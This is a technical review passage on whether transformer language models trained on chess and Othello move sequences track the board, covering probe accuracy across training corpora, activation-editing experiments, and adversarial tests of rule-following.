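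These differences are far larger than the differences in legal-move rate, and the number of examples does not explain them. The Stockfish corpus has nearly 8 million games that end under the rules, but the 2 million random games gave a better result (33%). Balogh and Jelasity conclude that whether play is random or purposeful matters more here than the share of games that end early. They do not specify which kind of play produced the test games, and random test games would have favoured the models trained on random games.

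Early endings do seem to matter for Lichess. Training on all the legal moves removes them from the target, and the Lichess model's score then rises from 31% to 61%. The same change lowers the Millionbase score to zero, probably because that corpus has too few rule-imposed endings for the model to learn when the marker belongs. The Stockfish score rises only from 25% to 27%, possibly because White, playing at full strength, delivers most of the mates in that corpus, which would leave the model with few examples of mates by Black.

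## How accurately the board can be decoded, corpus by corpus

A legal move doesn't reveal which position a model has computed, because the same move may be legal in many positions. A linear probe tests for the position itself. If $P_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to what really stands on square $i$, fitting the probe means reducing

$$\mathcal{L}_B = -\sum_{i=1}^{64} \log P_i(y_i)$$

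Karvonen went through the 10,000 fitting games five times, and Balogh and Jelasity went through their 50,000 once.

Let $E$ be the number of squares that the probe gets wrong, and $U$ the number of squares that hold a piece or that the probe fills with one. Then

$$\text{square accuracy} = 1 - \frac{E}{64}, \qquad \text{piece accuracy} = 1 - \frac{E}{U}$$

The same $E$ appears in both because an empty square that the probe leaves empty is never an error. In the example opening after 3.d4 h6, all 32 pieces are still on the board. If the probe puts White's knight on g1 instead of f3, two squares are wrong, so square accuracy is 62/64 (96.9%) and piece accuracy is 31/33 (93.9%). With only eight pieces left, the same mistake would still give a square accuracy of 96.9%, but piece accuracy would be 7/9 (77.8%).

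### The contrast in Othello

The question of whether the source of the games matters began with Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes two Othello models, one trained on random "synthetic" games and one on human championship games. Karvonen reports that the two sets contain 16 million and 132,921 games, but *Emergent World Representations* lists 20 million synthetic games for training and 140,526 human games in two collections. The larger collection has 132,921 games, and 80% of the combined total, about 112,000 games, went into training.

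| Measure | Untrained model | Human games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice moves that are illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes decoded the board only slightly better from the trained models than from an untrained one. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer, recovered nearly the whole board from the model trained on synthetic games and made over five times as many errors on the one trained on human games. The board was still much easier to decode from the latter than from an untrained model, so it had learned to track part of the position from human games.

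The choice of labels explained the weak linear results. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, used the same synthetic model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then worked, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025) put their error below 10% in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. If an activation rises when a disc belongs to the player to move, a white disc raises it on White's turns and lowers it on Black's, so a linear probe for "white" has no consistent signal to detect. Karvonen reports that the same approach still gave poor results on the model trained on human games.

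### Too few games, or the wrong kind

The synthetic training set was nearly 180 times as large as the human one, so the model trained on human games may have seen too few of them. Human games may also be less useful for teaching a model to track the board. A model can predict random moves only by working out which moves are legal, whereas players' habits and familiar sequences help it predict human moves without tracking the whole board.

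Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, favoured the second view. They examined only the predictions of Li and colleagues' two trained models, without probes. Their compression test uses two openings that lead to the same board. The model generates 30 continuations after one opening, using only moves it gives a probability above 1%. If any of those moves has a probability of 1% or less after the other opening, the model fails for that board. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, while the one trained on human games scored 0.00, the same as an untrained model.

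The distinction test takes two different boards and measures how well a model identifies continuations that are legal on one but not the other. The model trained on synthetic games identified all of them (a recall of 1.00), and 99% of the distinctions it drew were correct. The model trained on human games identified 27%, and 65% of its distinctions were correct.

Vafa and colleagues also let each model play out games while a program sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both models produced only valid games. With 1% of moves replaced, 66% of the human model's games were still valid, compared with 99% of the synthetic model's. At 10%, the figures were 5% and 97%. At the 1% rate, about 55% of 60-move games would have no replacements, so the human model must have failed in most of the games that had any.

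These differences are large, but parts of the method favour the synthetic model. The boards in the compression and distinction tests came from random games, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on championship play. The 1% threshold also counts against the human model, as it does in the overlap measure for chess, because bad legal moves get low probabilities. The compression test is strict as well. If each move had a 99% chance of passing, the chance of all the moves passing in 30 continuations of 50 moves would be $0.99^{1500}$, less than one in a million. Above all, the tests compare models whose training sets differed almost 180-fold in size, so they cannot separate the effect of the kind of games from the effect of their number.

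Another experiment in the same paper better supports the idea that purposeful data are the wrong kind. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan and used a linear probe to decode the current intersection. The probe was right 91% of the time for a transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, 92% for a much larger one trained on 31 million routes that allowed for traffic, and 99% for one trained on 91 million random walks. The random walks were also the largest set, which may explain some of the difference, but the tenfold increase in purposeful journeys had added only one percentage point.

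In Othello, by contrast, models trained on human games made fewer illegal moves than models trained on the same number of synthetic games. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on subsets of the two Othello collections. With 20,000 games, models not pretrained on ordinary text chose illegal moves 5% to 18% of the time when trained on human games and 24% to 38% when trained on synthetic ones. The full human set, about 120,000 games in this study, lowered the range to 3.6% to 5.7%. With two million synthetic games the range was still 7.7% to 16.3%, and it fell below 0.1% only with the full synthetic set of more than 20 million games. As in chess, the comparison is uneven, because each model was tested on games of its own kind and the favourite move in a human game is easier to get right. These figures also measure move legality, not how accurately the board can be decoded.

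### Sixteen million human chess games

Karvonen's switch to chess directly tested whether the shortage of games mattered, since the Lichess set was about 120 times the size of the larger human Othello collection. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the 16-layer model and 99.1% on the 8-layer model. On untrained models of the same sizes, the best probes reached 74.7% and 75.0%.

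An untrained model scores well above zero because many squares are empty or hold the piece that usually stands there, and because, as Li and colleagues point out for Othello, random weights still preserve some information about the moves. Training reduces the errors from about 25% of squares to 0.4%.

Human games can therefore produce a model from which the board can be decoded almost completely. This rules out the claim that human games always prevent accurate decoding, but it doesn't show that the number of games was the whole problem in Othello, because Karvonen also changed the game. Most chess moves alter two squares, whereas one Othello disc can flip others along several lines at once. The PGN text also names the moving piece and marks captures, while an Othello move names only a square. The experiment included no small set of human games and no set of random games, so it could not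 show how using fewer games or random games would change the result in chess.

### The six corpora compared

Both comparisons come from Balogh and Jelasity (2026). The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on their models, averaged over the moves of 15,000 unseen games. The last two columns are for models trained to predict all legal moves instead of the move played.

| Corpus | Next-token: squares | Next-token: pieces | All legal moves: squares | All legal moves: pieces |
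|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 games | 84.2% | 60.1% | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 90.1% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 70.4% |
| Random, 2 million games | 91.8% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Random, 10 million games | 95.5% | 88.1% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 96.4% | 88.6% | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 97.0% | 91.8% | 97.3% | 92.6% |

The two sets of 500,000 games allow a matched comparison that Othello research lacked. After next-token training, a probe recovered the position more accurately from the Millionbase model than from the random-game model, by 6.0 points on squares and 14.7 on pieces, even though the random set contains more plies. This counts against the view that purposeful games are worse for learning a readable board. The two models have almost identical legal-move rates, so comparing only those rates would miss this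 large difference.

Corpus size has an even larger effect. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million raises square accuracy by 11.4 points and piece accuracy by 28.1 points, although the model with more games also trained for longer. The model trained on 2 million random games outperforms the one trained on 500,000 human games.

The differences among the three largest corpora are much smaller. Lichess leads the large random set by 1.4 points on squares and 3.7 on pieces, but it has about 17% more plies. Stockfish has the fewest plies of the three but still leads the large random set by 0.9 points on squares and 0.5 on pieces. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and a half-point gap could easily change if the researchers retrained both models from different starting weights.

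Vafa and colleagues concluded that in Othello, models recover more structure from random data than from real data. In chess, the matched pair shows the opposite for board decoding: the board is decoded more accurately from the model trained on real games. The large corpora show a small difference in the same direction. Both findings can be true. A probe measures whether the position is present in the activations, while the compression and distinction tests measure whether the model's predictions treat positions consistently, so a model could have a readable board and still fail those tests.

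Training on all the legal moves lowers probe accuracy for five of the six corpora and raises it slightly for Lichess, even though the rules alone determine that target. A model therefore doesn't need the full list of legal moves as a target to develop a readable board. Models trained together with a built-in probe reach square accuracies of 97.9% to 100.0%, because their loss directly rewards a readable board.

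### Empty squares and whole boards

The definitions of the two accuracies make it possible to estimate how much the empty squares help. Rearranging them gives

$$U = 64 \times \frac{1 - \text{square accuracy}}{1 - \text{piece accuracy}}$$

This calculation is exact for a single board but only approximate for averages. It gives about 24 squares for Lichess and the large random set, 25 for Millionbase and 20 for Stockfish. On a typical board, the probe therefore correctly labels about 40 of the 64 squares as empty. A probe that predicted "empty" everywhere would score over 60% on squares and zero on pieces.

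Emptier boards also inflate the Stockfish model's per-square accuracy. Its lead over the model trained on the large random set shrinks by nearly half when accuracy is measured by piece instead of by square.

This objection applies less to Karvonen's result. The paper gives an F1 score for each kind of piece, which combines the share of predicted pieces that are actually there with the share of real pieces that the probe finds. These scores range from 0.983 to 0.998 for the trained 16-layer model and from 0.473 to 0.667 for the untrained one, which already scores 0.818 on empty squares. Most of the improvement from training is therefore in decoding pieces. If about 24 squares on each board are occupied and all the errors fall on them, a square accuracy of 99.6% corresponds to a piece accuracy of about 99%.

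A high score per square can still leave many boards with a mistake. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with all 64 squares right would be

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

Doubling the error rate, which gives 99.2% accuracy per square, would lower the share of fully correct boards to about 60%, and the 99.1% accuracy of Karvonen's smaller model would give 56%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely, since a misplaced knight makes two squares wrong at once. If all errors came in such pairs, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that about 88% of boards were fully correct. At that accuracy, the share cannot be lower than about 74% however the errors are distributed, because boards average only 0.256 wrong squares and every faulty board has at least one.

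It is much less certain that whole boards can be decoded correctly from the 2026 next-token models. The Lichess model's probe gets an average of 1.9 squares wrong per board. If errors were independent, about 14% of its boards would be fully correct, compared with 10% for Stockfish, 5% for the large random set and 0.1% for Millionbase. The true shares are probably higher, since errors tend to concentrate in late positions, leaving many early boards fully correct. But with an average of nearly two errors per board, every board could still contain at least one.

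*Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models directly to track the board exactly, using a supervised benchmark of 10 million games. The benchmark is meant for comparing sequence-model designs and measures how well they can learn this task. The probe studies instead test whether models represent the board when they are trained only to predict the next token.

### Late positions and familiar positions

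Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes become steadily worse at identifying pieces as a game goes on. Square accuracy doesn't reveal this decline because captures keep adding empty squares, which are easy to classify. They suspected that the probes had become biased towards predicting "empty", so they tried giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times as much weight in the probe's loss. Piece accuracy improved only slightly and overall accuracy fell a little, so this bias explains little of the problem. The model may no longer represent where some pieces are, or its last layer may represent their positions in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

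The decline also complicates the comparison between corpora, because random games last longer than human ones. Late positions therefore make up a larger share of the tests on random games.

Human positions may be easier to decode than random ones at the same stage of a game. Human players often castle and leave the pawns in front of the king on their starting squares, so a probe that detects a few signs of a normal human game can guess many other squares correctly. Random games have fewer such patterns. Because Balogh and Jelasity fitted and tested each probe on games from the corpus that trained the model, some of the human and engine advantage could come from more predictable positions rather than better tracking.

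Millionbase keeps almost exactly the same lead over the small random set, at 6.1 points on squares and 14.1 on pieces, when the models are trained on all the legal moves and the target no longer depends on which move the players chose. The players' preferences as a training target therefore don't seem to create the gap. The positions and move sequences that those preferences lead to are a more likely cause, but it remains unclear whether they help the model to learn or only make the test easier. Scoring all the models on a common set of positions would help to settle this, as would fitting probes to an untrained model on each corpus, to measure how much a probe can guess when the model has learned nothing.

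### Why 99.6% and 97.0% are hard to compare

Karvonen's 16-layer model and Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess model were trained on nearly the same games, but decoding the board from the second gives more than seven times as many wrong squares. Balogh and Jelasity describe their accuracies as comparable with Karvonen's or better, which is true of most of their models with a built-in probe, but all their other models fall below Karvonen's 99.1% and 99.6%.

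Some of the gap comes from how the pieces are labelled. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so "mine" always means the same colour within each set. This avoids the reversal of colours between moves that made the early linear probes in Othello fail. Balogh and Jelasity used one set of probes for both players and labelled pieces as white or black, which they acknowledge is harder for a linear probe to learn.

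The models also differ. Karvonen's had the hints in PGN text and was trained for about three times as many passes through the games. The 2026 model has more parameters but fewer layers.

The layer where the probe reads the activations may matter most. Karvonen probed every layer and reported the best result. The probe was most accurate at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, and the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to reach a similar accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the model must turn what it has computed into a next-token prediction. In Othello, the nonlinear probe's error on the synthetic model rose from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8, the last layer.

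This choice could also affect the gaps between the six corpora, and perhaps their order. For the Othello model trained on human games, the board was most readable at layer 4, where the error was 9.4%, compared with 12.4% at the last layer. If the best layer also differs between chess models trained on different games, comparing each model at its best layer could give different results.

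## Whether the decoded board decides the next move

A linear probe can decode a board that the model doesn't use to choose its moves, because activations include results that later layers don't use, and the probe detects these as readily as those that affect the move. To test whether the model uses the decoded board, researchers can change the board representation inside the model, leave the move string unchanged, and check whether the next move fits the changed board. Li and colleagues first did this in Othello and concluded that the decoded board could control the model's moves in certain situations.

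### Deleting one pawn

Karvonen ran the experiment on the two chess models trained on Lichess games. A blog post on the work, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, describes one case, in which the model is about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3.

The first step is to find the piece that the model is about to move, by taking the most probable character each time until the move is complete. Deleting a random piece instead would leave most of the model's likely moves legal, and the test would show little. The next step is to remove the c2 pawn twice, once from a copy of the real board and once from the activations:

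$$x' = x - \alpha\, w$$

Here $x$ is the 512 activations after a layer, $w$ is the c2 probe's weights for "my pawn", scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The best setting for the 16-layer model was $\alpha = 2$ at every other layer from 5 to 13. The move string stays the same, so nothing in the input indicates that the pawn is gone. The edited model then produces five moves at a temperature of one, and a program checks whether each is legal on the board without the pawn.

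The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Model | Board used to judge the moves | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Changed | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| 16 layers | Real | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | Changed | 41.0% | 90.4% |
| 8 layers | Real | 99.8% | 81.8% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less conclusive than it looks. Without the edit, most illegal moves are by the deleted piece. Any vector that made the model less likely to move that piece would remove them, whether it represented "there is a pawn on c2" or only "move the c2 pawn".

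The results on the real board help separate these two explanations. After the edit, 92.0% of the moves are legal on the changed board but only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% are legal only on the changed board, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn still stands on the real board. The unedited model hardly ever makes an illegal move, so at least some of the time the edit makes the model treat the square as empty, as well as making it less likely to move the pawn.

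The method is crude. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model repeats its original move, and if it is too large, the output turns into random characters. Searching for a suitable $\alpha$ in each position raised the success rate to about 98%, but the search chose $\alpha$ by checking whether the resulting moves were legal. When Karvonen decoded the board again after deleting the c2 pawn, the pawn was gone, but White's other pawns had also become less distinct.

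### More edits, in chess and Othello

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (January 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, describes similar edits to a 12-layer model. The model was trained on 94 million fast Lichess games from June 2023, played by people and bots rated from 700 to over 3000. The measure is the share of probability the model assigns to next tokens that could belong to a legal move, so it covers only part of a move at a time. On the changed board, this share was 41.0% without an edit and 88.8% with one.

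The preprint adds a control that Karvonen's paper lacks. Adding the probe's vector left the model's top choice unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, while adding a random vector of the same length left it unchanged in 98.75%. So the effect depends on the direction of the edit, not just on its size.

One example in the preprint is stronger evidence than the deletions. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gives 75.8% of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. The edit rearranges only Black's pawns, putting one back on d7 and moving the one on e7 to e5. On the edited board, White's e4 pawn is blocked and has no legal move. After the edit, the model gives moves from e4 almost no probability and puts 76% on the d2 pawn. The edit subtracted nothing for e4, so suppressing moves from that square cannot explain the change. But this is a single example, and the preprint gives no success rate for such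 edits.

A model may still use its decoded board when an edit fails. The preprint also tested edits along directions taken from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many features without using labels such as "pawn on c2". These edits barely improved on the 41.0%, although the same model responded to edits made with the linear probes.

Othello allows a cleaner test, because changing one disc can make moves legal or illegal on other squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the Othello model trained on synthetic games in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They changed discs in 1,000 test positions and counted as errors the legal moves that the model left out and the illegal ones that it included. The average error count fell nearly to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. They edited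 every layer and tried many edit strengths for each position, so the result shows how well an edit can work under favourable conditions.

All these experiments add a vector to the model's activations. They show that later layers respond to the board directions, but the edited activations may be unlike any that arise in a real game. The experiments therefore don't show how much the model's predicted move depends on the decoded board when its activations are left unedited.

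### A nearly perfect probe that hardly helps

Balogh and Jelasity looked for the connection without editing anything. One test was joint training, in which the model's loss includes the errors of a built-in board probe. If illegal moves come from a poorly tracked board, a model trained to track the board better should make fewer of them.

Training the model jointly with the probe did not improve the legal-move rate for any of the six corpora. With 500,000 random games, joint training raised the probe's piece accuracy from 60.1% to 95.5%, but the legal-move rate fell from 96.34% to 96.12%. With Lichess games, the joint probe got 99.99% of pieces right, but the legal-move rate was 99.83%, compared with 99.85% without joint training. Changing the weight of the probe's errors in the loss made no meaningful difference in early trials.

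The jointly trained model did somewhat better in unusual positions. After 60 random opening plies, the ordinary Lichess model failed in 49.5% of games against an opponent playing random legal moves, compared with 34.3% for the jointly trained model. The comparison uses only one trained model of each kind.

The lack of improvement on ordinary games may mean that the model chooses its moves without the decoded board. It may instead mean that the ordinary model already tracks the board well enough, but in a form that a linear probe on the last layer cannot decode, so joint training only adds a copy that is easier to decode. The results of Toshniwal and colleagues fit the second explanation. After training on 200,000 games, their model nearly always tracked the pieces' positions correctly. Its remaining mistakes mostly involved blocked lines and checks, and better tracking would not correct those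 mistakes.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves that are legal on the decoded board with the moves the model gives at least 1% probability. The two sets differed widely, even when joint training had made the probe almost perfect. As with the overlap measure for legal moves, much of this difference would arise for human and engine games simply because the model imitates them successfully.

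### Making the decoded board as wrong as possible

Another of their tests uses an adversary, a program that plays only legal moves and tries to make the model break a rule. The adversary plays White. At each turn it considers every legal move and chooses the one after which the probe's loss is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \mathcal{L}_B(M, sa)$$

where $sa$ is the move string $s$ with the move $a$ added, and $M$ is the model, which replies for Black. If the model relies on the decoded board, it should make illegal moves when that board is badly wrong.

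The adversary increased the probe's errors, but it made the models fail less often than an opponent that chose its moves at random. Against the models trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, the adversary succeeded in 88.6%, 77.9% and 54.1% of games, while the random opponent succeeded in 95.4%, 85.4% and 67.3%. Against the Lichess model with the LLaMA design, the adversary succeeded in 9.6% of games and the random opponent in 22.9%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the causal link between the decoded board and the next move is weak.

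The breakdown of the failures weakens that conclusion, because the totals also count false endings and tokens that do not form a move. If only illegal moves count, the probe-error adversary beats random play against all three random-game models, with 70.0%, 38.5% and 13.4% compared with 60.9%, 29.8% and 9.3%. Its games were also shorter, averaging 35 to 46 plies after the opening instead of 79 to 107, so the models had fewer chances to go wrong. Per ply, illegal moves were two to three and a half times as common as against random play. At least these models, then, do make more illegal moves in positions where the probe does badly. This could still be because some positions are hard for both the probe and the model, without one depending on the other.

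If the model had acted on a wrong decoded board, its illegal moves should often be legal on that board. The table gives the share of illegal moves that were legal on the decoded board in games with the probe-error adversary.

| Corpus | Ordinary next-token training | With a joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 games | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 0.305 | 0.258 |
| Random, 2 million games | 0.279 | 0.107 |
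| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 0.193 | 0.023 |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 0.181 | 0.034 |
| Random, 10 million games | 0.144 | 0.051 |

(At one point Balogh and Jelasity's text describes these as moves that are illegal on both boards, but their argument requires the definition used here, which is also the one in their caption.)

Most of the illegal moves are also illegal on the decoded board, so errors in that board cannot fully explain them. But a model could use a correct board and still misapply a rule, for example by moving a piece that shields its king from check, which would be illegal on both the actual and decoded boards.

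The shares also depend heavily on the probe's accuracy. A perfect probe would always decode the real board, where no illegal move is legal, so the share would be zero whether or not the model used the board. This probably explains why the shares are highest for the two smallest corpora, which have the least accurate probes, and why they fall under joint training. The shares therefore can't be used to rank the corpora by how much the models rely on the board. A better comparison would count how many of the illegal moves are legal on boards with the same number of randomly placed errors.

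### What orthogonal gradients can show

The last of these tests compares gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise a loss fastest. Balogh and Jelasity calculated the gradients of the next-token loss and the probe's loss at the last layer, then measured the cosine of the angle between them over 10,000 games. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Under next-token training, the average cosine ranged from 0.010 for the 2 million random games to 0.034 for Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

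The last layer has 768 numbers, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of two random directions has an average of zero and a typical size of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

The test therefore rules out strong alignment but cannot distinguish two separate tasks from two tasks that overlap modestly. Over 10,000 games, the alignment between unrelated directions should average very close to zero, so the small positive averages may reflect a slight overlap.

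There is a more basic problem with using gradients to test dependence. Both the model's output step and the probe are linear, so the gradients have the form

$$g_{\text{token}} = U^\top (p - t), \qquad g_{\text{board}} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} V_i^\top (P_i - e_i)$$

where $U$ and $V_i$ are the weights of the output step and of the probe for square $i$, $p$ and $P_i$ are their probabilities, and $t$ and $e_i$ have a 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Each gradient depends on the errors that remain. Suppose that after 3.d4 h6 the model expects White to capture on e5, but the player brings out the bishop from f1. Both moves are legal, and the error concerns the player's preference. The next-token gradient would point towards the bishop move even if the model had worked out both moves from a perfect board. The probe's gradient would depend on whichever squares it was unsure about, and these may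 have nothing to do with either move. With a nearly perfect joint probe, there is hardly any error left to give the gradient a meaningful direction.

Work on Othello variants also shows that the angle between directions does not reliably predict their effects. *MetaOthello* (2026) compares the variants' board directions in models trained on a mixture of games. For one pair of variants, the similarity was 0.03, the same as for random directions. After a transformation that aligned the two sets, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. For another pair with only moderate similarity, one game's directions could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions.

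### Middle layers and the last layer

The two groups of experiments look at different places in the model. The chess edits mostly change the middle layers, while Balogh and Jelasity read the board and calculate the gradients at the last one. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, with these success rates on the changed board:

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
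| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone works almost as well as the best edit to several layers. Editing the last layer alone gives a success rate of 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without any edit. Edits to the first two layers do worse than no edit, probably because a single-layer edit has to be strong and these layers have not yet computed the board state.

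*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* reports the same pattern in its 12-layer model. Edits work best at layers 3 to 7, although the probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8. The preprint attributes this to late edits coming after the model has used the board. The last layers can still hold a readable board, but little or no computation remains to turn an edit into a different move.

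The two sets of results are therefore largely compatible. In Karvonen's own model, the board at the last layer had almost no effect on the move, and Balogh and Jelasity found the same there with other methods. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the decoded boards have "no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models". That may be true of the boards they decoded, but they did not test the layers where edits work. For models trained on Lichess games, the edits are good evidence that a board in the middle layers influences the next move, though the model may also rely on familiar move sequences.

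### Whether the games make a difference

All the successful chess edits were made on models trained on Lichess games. No one appears to have run the same edit on chess models trained on different corpora, so it is unknown whether training on engine games or random games changes how much a model relies on its board.

The Othello results give only a rough indication of how the source of games affects the response to edits, because the model trained on human games, which responded poorly, was also trained on far fewer games. Karvonen's results show that a chess model trained on human games can respond well to edits.

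Training on random games might make a model's moves depend more on the decoded board, because random games contain no familiar sequences that the model could use instead. By the same reasoning, random games should also have made the board easier to decode, but in the matched comparison of 500,000 games each, decoding worked better after training on human games.

Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, so other researchers could apply the pawn deletion to the middle layers of all six next-token models. The two models trained on 500,000 games would be the most useful pair to compare because they have nearly the same legal-move rate but very different probe accuracies. An edit could show whether the model whose board is easier to decode also relies on it more. The researchers would need to test both models on the same positions. Edits like the one that blocked the e4 pawn would be more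 informative than deletions.

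## Keeping to the rules in unusual positions

Soundness is a stricter standard than a high legal-move rate, because it covers every valid move string, including strings that no sensible player would produce. With $m(s)$ again as the model's move after the string $s$ and $W(s)$ as the legal moves there, a model is sound when

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every valid } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing$$

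The condition on $W(s)$ leaves out checkmate and stalemate. Soundness also depends on how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. The tests below use greedy decoding.

One valid string followed by an illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound. No legal-move rate can show that it is sound, because the rate is an average. If $D(s)$ is the share of test positions that follow the string $s$, then

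$$R = \sum_s D(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\,m(s) \in W(s)\,]$$

A string that never occurs in the test games has $D(s) = 0$, so a model could give an illegal move after every such string and still score 100%. Nearly all strings are missing from the test games. Chess allows about 69 trillion valid strings of ten plies, and the Lichess corpus of 16 million games contains at most 16 million of them.

The legal-move rates had already shown that all six next-token models are unsound by this standard. The Lichess model's rate of 99.85% on 10,000 games corresponds to about 1,000 illegal moves, each a counterexample. Testing against an adversary also shows how easily an opponent playing legal moves can lead the model into a mistake, and what kind of mistake it makes.

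### Four ways to play White

The main tests come from Balogh and Jelasity, whose paper the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026. They took 1,000 ten-move openings from each model's own training games. The paper generally counts single moves, so these openings are probably ten plies long. A program then played White against the model until the game finished or the model failed. The program chose White's moves in one of these ways:

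- The random opponent gives every legal move the same chance.
- The preferred-move opponent plays the legal move that the model itself considers most probable.
- The least-expected-move opponent plays the legal move that the model considers least probable. Vafa and colleagues introduced this method.
- The illegal-reply search looks one ply ahead for the move that makes an illegal reply most probable.

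With $M(b \mid sa)$ as the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after White adds the move $a$ to the string, the search plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

After 3.d4 h6 in the example opening, the search would try each of White's 36 legal moves, find Black's most probable illegal reply to each, and play the move whose illegal reply has the highest probability. This takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as the methods that run the model once per turn.

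The search can still miss a White move that would make the model reply illegally. Suppose that after one White move, Black's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 30% and a legal reply has 35%. After another White move, an illegal reply has 20% and no legal reply has more than 15%. The search plays the first move, which has the more probable illegal reply, and the model answers legally. The second move would have produced an illegal reply. The search's success rate is therefore a lower limit on how often some White move would have produced one.

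### Starting from familiar openings

The table shows the share of games in which each next-token model failed. The search column is for a version that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest.

| Corpus | Random opponent | Preferred-move opponent | Illegal-reply search, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% |
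| Random, 10 million games | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% |
| Random, 2 million games | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Random, 500,000 games | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% |

The original search, which uses only the most probable illegal reply, succeeded in about 39% of games against the Lichess model and 97.2% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games. The two models make legal moves at almost the same rate on their own test games.

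Models trained on more games are generally harder to defeat, but the number of games does not explain the whole pattern. The Stockfish corpus is smaller than the largest random corpus, yet the model trained on it fails much less often against both the random opponent and the search.

The setup may put the Stockfish model at a disadvantage compared with the Lichess model. White in the Stockfish corpus is always the program playing at superhuman strength, so the model has seen few games in which White makes a series of bad moves. The Lichess corpus also has about twice as many games.

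Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests on models with the LLaMA design. The original search succeeded in 65.9% of games against the Lichess model, 83.8% against the Stockfish model, 97.9% against the model trained on 10 million random games and 99.8% against the Millionbase model. The corpora rank in the same order as before, but the Lichess model fails far more often than its GPT-2 counterpart. The Lichess model's apparent reliability therefore depends on its design as well as its corpus.

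### Illegal moves, false endings and long games

These failure rates again include false endings and malformed moves, and longer games give a model more chances to fail. The next table separates the illegal moves made against the random opponent. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the model made half of the plies.

| Corpus | Games ending in an illegal move | Mean plies after the opening | Illegal moves per 1,000 model moves |
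|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million games | 9.3% | 106.5 | 1.7 |
| Lichess | 4.9% | 50.4 | 1.9 |
| Stockfish | 12.1% | 51.8 | 4.7 |
| Random, 2 million games | 29.8% | 92.9 | 6.4 |
| Random, 500,000 games | 60.9% | 79.0 | 15 |
| Millionbase | 72.4% | 65.4 | 22 |

By this measure, the model trained on 10 million random games follows the rules about as well as the Lichess model, even though it fails in six times as many games overall. Models trained on purposeful games probably checkmate a random opponent quickly, while training only on random games does not teach a model to finish the game. The comparison somewhat favours the models trained on random games, because a random opponent produces positions much like those in their training data.

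False endings account for much of the search's success against the model trained on 10 million random games. Illegal moves ended 44.5% of the search's games against this model, and false endings ended 50.2%. Against the model trained on 500,000 random games, the figures were 84.2% and 15.3%. Illegal moves become harder to provoke as the training set grows, but false endings do not.

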